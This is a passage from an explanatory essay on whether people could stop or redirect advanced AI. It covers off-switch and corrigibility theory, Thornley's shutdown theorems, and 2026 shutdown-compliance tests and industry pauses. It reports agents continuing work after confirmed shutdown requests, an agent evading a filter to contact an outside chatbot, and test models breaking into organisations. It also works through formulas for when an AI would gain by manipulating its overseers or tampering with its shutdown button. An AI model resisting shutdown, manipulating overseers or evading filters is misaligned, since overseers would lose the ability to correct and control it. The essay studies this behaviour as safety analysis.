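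Slight concern for humans would do more to prevent extinction than to prevent mass death, because preserving some people takes fewer resources than protecting everyone during a rapid industrial expansion. This helps explain why Christiano expects some kindness from AI but still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks slight concern might be enough to save humanity. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he expects a large fraction of people to die if misaligned AI takes over, but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

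People could also live comfortably after losing control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers an outcome like Bales's flourishing Earth likely, perhaps because AI would care about human welfare at least slightly. A millionth of the Sun's output would make people far richer in energy than they are now, yet they would have no say over the other 99.9999%. Yudkowsky and Soares would still regard this as a tragedy on a cosmic scale. They are no more attracted to the idea of an AI keeping people as relics of its own history, which they call horrible in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*

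It would take much less for people to lose control than to go extinct. If an indifferent AI had the power to decide how warm Earth becomes, or whether sunlight reaches it, people would already have lost control over those decisions, even if the AI happened to leave them enough to live on.

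## Whether people could still stop or redirect it

People would still decide the pace and direction of technological progress if they could stop or redirect an AI system before its influence became irreversible. The *control problem* is how to ensure that a superintelligent system acts in people's interests. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the two groups into which Bostrom sorts possible solutions. *Capability control* limits what the system can do, for example by isolating it or running it on slow hardware. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals, for example by giving it ethical rules or training it to stay within limits.

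Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants both have drawbacks. Sealing an AI in a room with no way to communicate would prevent it from harming people, but also from curing them. Shaping what an AI wants involves all the difficulties of training. An off switch seems simpler, but a capable enough AI might prevent people from pressing it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has thought of an action worth *U* to her, and *U* could be positive or negative. The robot can act without asking, which is worth E[*U*] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling her the plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when *U* is positive,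 so deferring is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)].

This is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so the robot never does better by disabling its switch.

Suppose *U*, the value of an action, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Switching off is worth 0, so deferring is worse than switching off once *e* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

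| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The robot also responds differently to an unreliable person. In the first row it switches itself off, which is safe, but in the other two it goes ahead without her. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would therefore ignore someone who was right 97% of the time.

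Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. At β = 5, she would wrongly block the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one only 2% of the time. The robot would still defer to her if it were 60% confident that the action was good, and override her if it were 99% confident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

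A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it very unsure of *U*, because it would then be much less useful. The robot might also have other ways to learn *U*. If it could disable its switch, find out for itself and then decide, it would get the full 6 without the risk of human error.

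The result depends most on the assumption that the robot wants what is best for the person. A robot might instead gain 10 whenever the action goes ahead, whatever happens to her. In the first row, she would allow the action 60% of the time, so deferring would be worth 6 to this robot and acting would be worth 10. The game shows why a well-meaning but uncertain AI would accept correction, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an AI with its own goals.

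### Corrigibility

A safer design would accept correction even if it had the wrong goal and no doubts about it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They want such a system to:

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them;
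- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone presses the shutdown button. If the reward is worth 90 units, the agent still has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. At 110 units, it has a reason to press the button itself. At exactly 100, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. When Soares and colleagues examined several proposals, nobody had shown that any of them met all the requirements.

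### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that explain why even this is difficult.

Under the conditions of the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to make that happen. One of those conditions is that the agent cares only about results and has no objection to tampering in itself.

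The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. A useful agent has to distinguish between slightly better and slightly worse results. If it were exactly indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to earn £5, it would prefer staying on to earn £6 over shutting down. To keep the agent indifferent, designers would have to balance the two outcomes perfectly in every situation.

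The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would lose 40 units if it were shut down ten steps from now, and it could prevent the shutdown by tampering today. If it values each step at half the one before, it would give up only 0.04 units today to do so. If it values each step at 0.9 times the one before, it would give up about 14 units, and at 0.99 times, about 36. Long projects need patient agents, but patience also makes an agent willing to give up more to keep control of its shutdown button.

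Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an AI's choice in two ways. The AI may care about respecting people's wishes, in which case it no longer cares only about results. The request also gives the AI evidence that something is wrong.

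For example, suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that people would ask it to stop in 90% of the catastrophic cases and 5% of the others. If they ask, its estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise to about 15%. If the AI values success at 1 and a catastrophe at −50, the plan's expected value falls from about 0.5 before the request to about −7 after it, so the AI should stop.

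This works only if the AI regards the catastrophe as a loss. Thorstad accepts that an AI with little concern for people could ignore the request, but he thinks anyone who expects such an AI has to argue for it separately. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't dangerous. The theorems therefore can't show that dangerous resistance is likely, though they do show which conditions engineers would have to break to prevent it.

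### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own way around the theorems uses the *preferential gaps* from his work on coherence. His agent has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would rather collect five coins than three before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down at midnight, however many coins each would bring. It therefore has no reason to give up coins to delay its shutdown.

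Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. One of the scores measured *neutrality*:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the agent brings about a game of length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that produces each half the time scores 1, while one that makes the game longer 90% of the time scores 0.47. The other score, usefulness, compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both.

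Thorstad thinks this safety requires giving up too much performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem. A company might accept this loss in a system that could resist shutdown, but its competitors might not. Nobody knows whether training that works in a grid world would also work in a large language model.

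### Influence over the people who hold the switch

Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI that wanted people to flourish might have a reason to weaken their control over it. He again considers an AI that sees no value in human correction. Killing everyone would defeat its goal of human flourishing, but it might still achieve that goal if it manipulated the few people who could overrule it.

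Suppose 10,000 people oversee an AI system that affects all eight billion people. If the AI's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, completely ruining the overseers' lives would reduce that sum by only about one part in 800,000. The AI would accept that loss if escaping their interference let it produce a larger total gain for everyone else. A goal that treated human self-government as valuable for everyone would guard against this better, because losing self-government would count as a loss for all eight billion people.

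Whether manipulation is worthwhile also depends on what happens if people discover it. Clark calculates the AI's net gain as

*R* = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

*q* is the chance that the manipulation works, Δ is what the AI gains if it does, *c* is what the AI gives up to attempt it, and *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes people to intervene. The AI expects to lose *d* to ordinary human interference and *d*′ if it provokes people. Suppose *q* is 50%, Δ is 6, *c* is 1, *d* is 10 and *d*′ is 100. If *p* is 10%, *R* is −7 and the AI would do better not to manipulate its overseers. If *p* is only 1%, *R* is 1.1 and the AI would do better to manipulate them.

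People might also intervene less because they have watched the AI behave well, and to an outside observer this could look the same as successful manipulation. An AI that expected its overseers to catch some of its mistakes would have a reason to keep them well informed, much as the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

### How current models respond to shutdown requests

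*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents at work and gave seven current models a way to check whether the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions with real software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on a single set, at 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying they had work to finish.

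Models disobeyed much more often when they couldn't check whether a request was genuine. On the second set of tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an impostor can also stop a model that obeys every message. When the researchers hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

These rates are low, but if 1% of 30,000 agents ignored an order to stop, 300 would keep working. Operators could still shut those agents down from outside. The tests measured whether models agree to stop when asked, so they provide little evidence about whether models could prevent a forced shutdown.

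### What the containment proof shows

Alfonseca and colleagues claim to prove that people cannot contain a superintelligence, even in principle. They start from Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it would harm people. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, one could write a second program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program, so no general method could decide whether it would do harm.

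The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about particular programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes this point about the halting problem in general. Alfonseca and colleagues also require the controller to allow everything harmless. A more cautious controller could block any action it couldn't prove safe. It would block some harmless actions but never allow a harmful one.

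Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no single method can check every possible AI. They propose building systems from components already proved safe, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. People can also check many facts about how a system is built without predicting its behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description stays within a certain size.

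Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods suit narrow jobs like scheduling trains, and that an AI able to deal with epidemics or poverty would need much more freedom. They may be right that nobody will be able to certify a powerful, general system as safe. But the same proof applies to ordinary software, and people control computers well enough without a perfect checker. The proof also implies that an AI could not get a guarantee about an arbitrary successor.

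### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments and companies can also control the pace and direction of AI directly, by limiting training, delaying releases or paying for different research. But they face a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that would be easy to reverse.

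Faster progress gives people less time to understand a technology before they depend on it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes a future in which AI does two years of research in two weeks and people try to keep up by reading AI-written reports. At that speed, AI would do about 13 years of research during a three-month public inquiry. An article in the National Law Review points out that most rules for AI assume that a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. It suggests that companies name a senior person with the authority to pause each highly autonomous system, and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

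Regulators could also limit how fast AI does research. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper that draws on Thornley's theorems, compares this to speed limits and braking standards, which ensure that a vehicle can stop in time. A limit on how much research AI may do between human reviews would work similarly.

AI may be easier to control than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because some of its dangers have appeared early. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI could still interrupt training without shutting down services that people depended on. The rest of 2026 offers some evidence of how companies and governments respond to a clear warning.

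### Pauses and promises in 2026

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had weakened a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the version of the policy introduced in February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

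Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work in the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

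OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

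On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ETV Bharat, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He called for outside evaluators in each leading company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

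Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei named METR as a suitable choice. They could tell the public much sooner that a company was moving too fast, but their access wouldn't give them the power to stop it. And a company can limit what outsiders report, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment, which was a separate project from the embedded evaluators. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

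On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as a deal to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Binding rules are taking longer. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

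By early November, none of this had visibly slowed Anthropic. METR's estimate of a doubled pace was for October, after Amodei's essay. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. New shareholders might welcome careful management, but they would also expect growth.

### The case against slowing down

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in three million deaths that AI could have prevented. By this arithmetic, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.04 percentage points. That is a very small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a particular pause would achieve it.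 A pause might not reduce the risk at all if nobody improved the safeguards during it.

Pausing AI training could even increase the danger. If chip factories kept running during the pause, companies would have more computing power when training resumed, and capabilities might then jump. Meanwhile, safety researchers would have to work with older models, whose faults might differ from those of the next generation. A strict global limit would also need an authority strong enough to inspect every large data centre, and a government could abuse that power.

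The most common objection to slowing or stopping AI development is that rivals would pull ahead. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who supports much stronger controls, writes in the Mail & Guardian that major powers fear this. Suppose five companies are within three months of each other. If the leader stops for a year and the others continue, the world's most advanced model arrives at most three months late, built by a company that may care less about safety. The objection is a good reason not to rely on one company's restraint, but it is weak against an agreement that covers all five. Such an agreement would work only if each company could check that the others were complying.

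### People's control and competition

The pauses are good evidence that people still control individual systems, because managers ordered training to stop and it stopped. OpenAI's September pause was also a sacrifice for the company, since it covered its most capable models and had no fixed end date.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that people control the pace of the whole field. Most of them followed accidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Short pauses also do little to slow a fast-moving company. A company progressing at twice its old pace that stopped completely for two weeks would still average 1.92 times its old pace over the year.

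Anthropic's policy change is the clearest sign of competition, because it made the company's willingness to pause depend partly on how far behind its rivals were. Amodei's call for coordination also implies that one company slowing down alone wouldn't solve the problem. Competition has made each company less willing to stop for long without the others, but it doesn't remove people's ability to stop. Governments could still require every company to pause, though none has so far.
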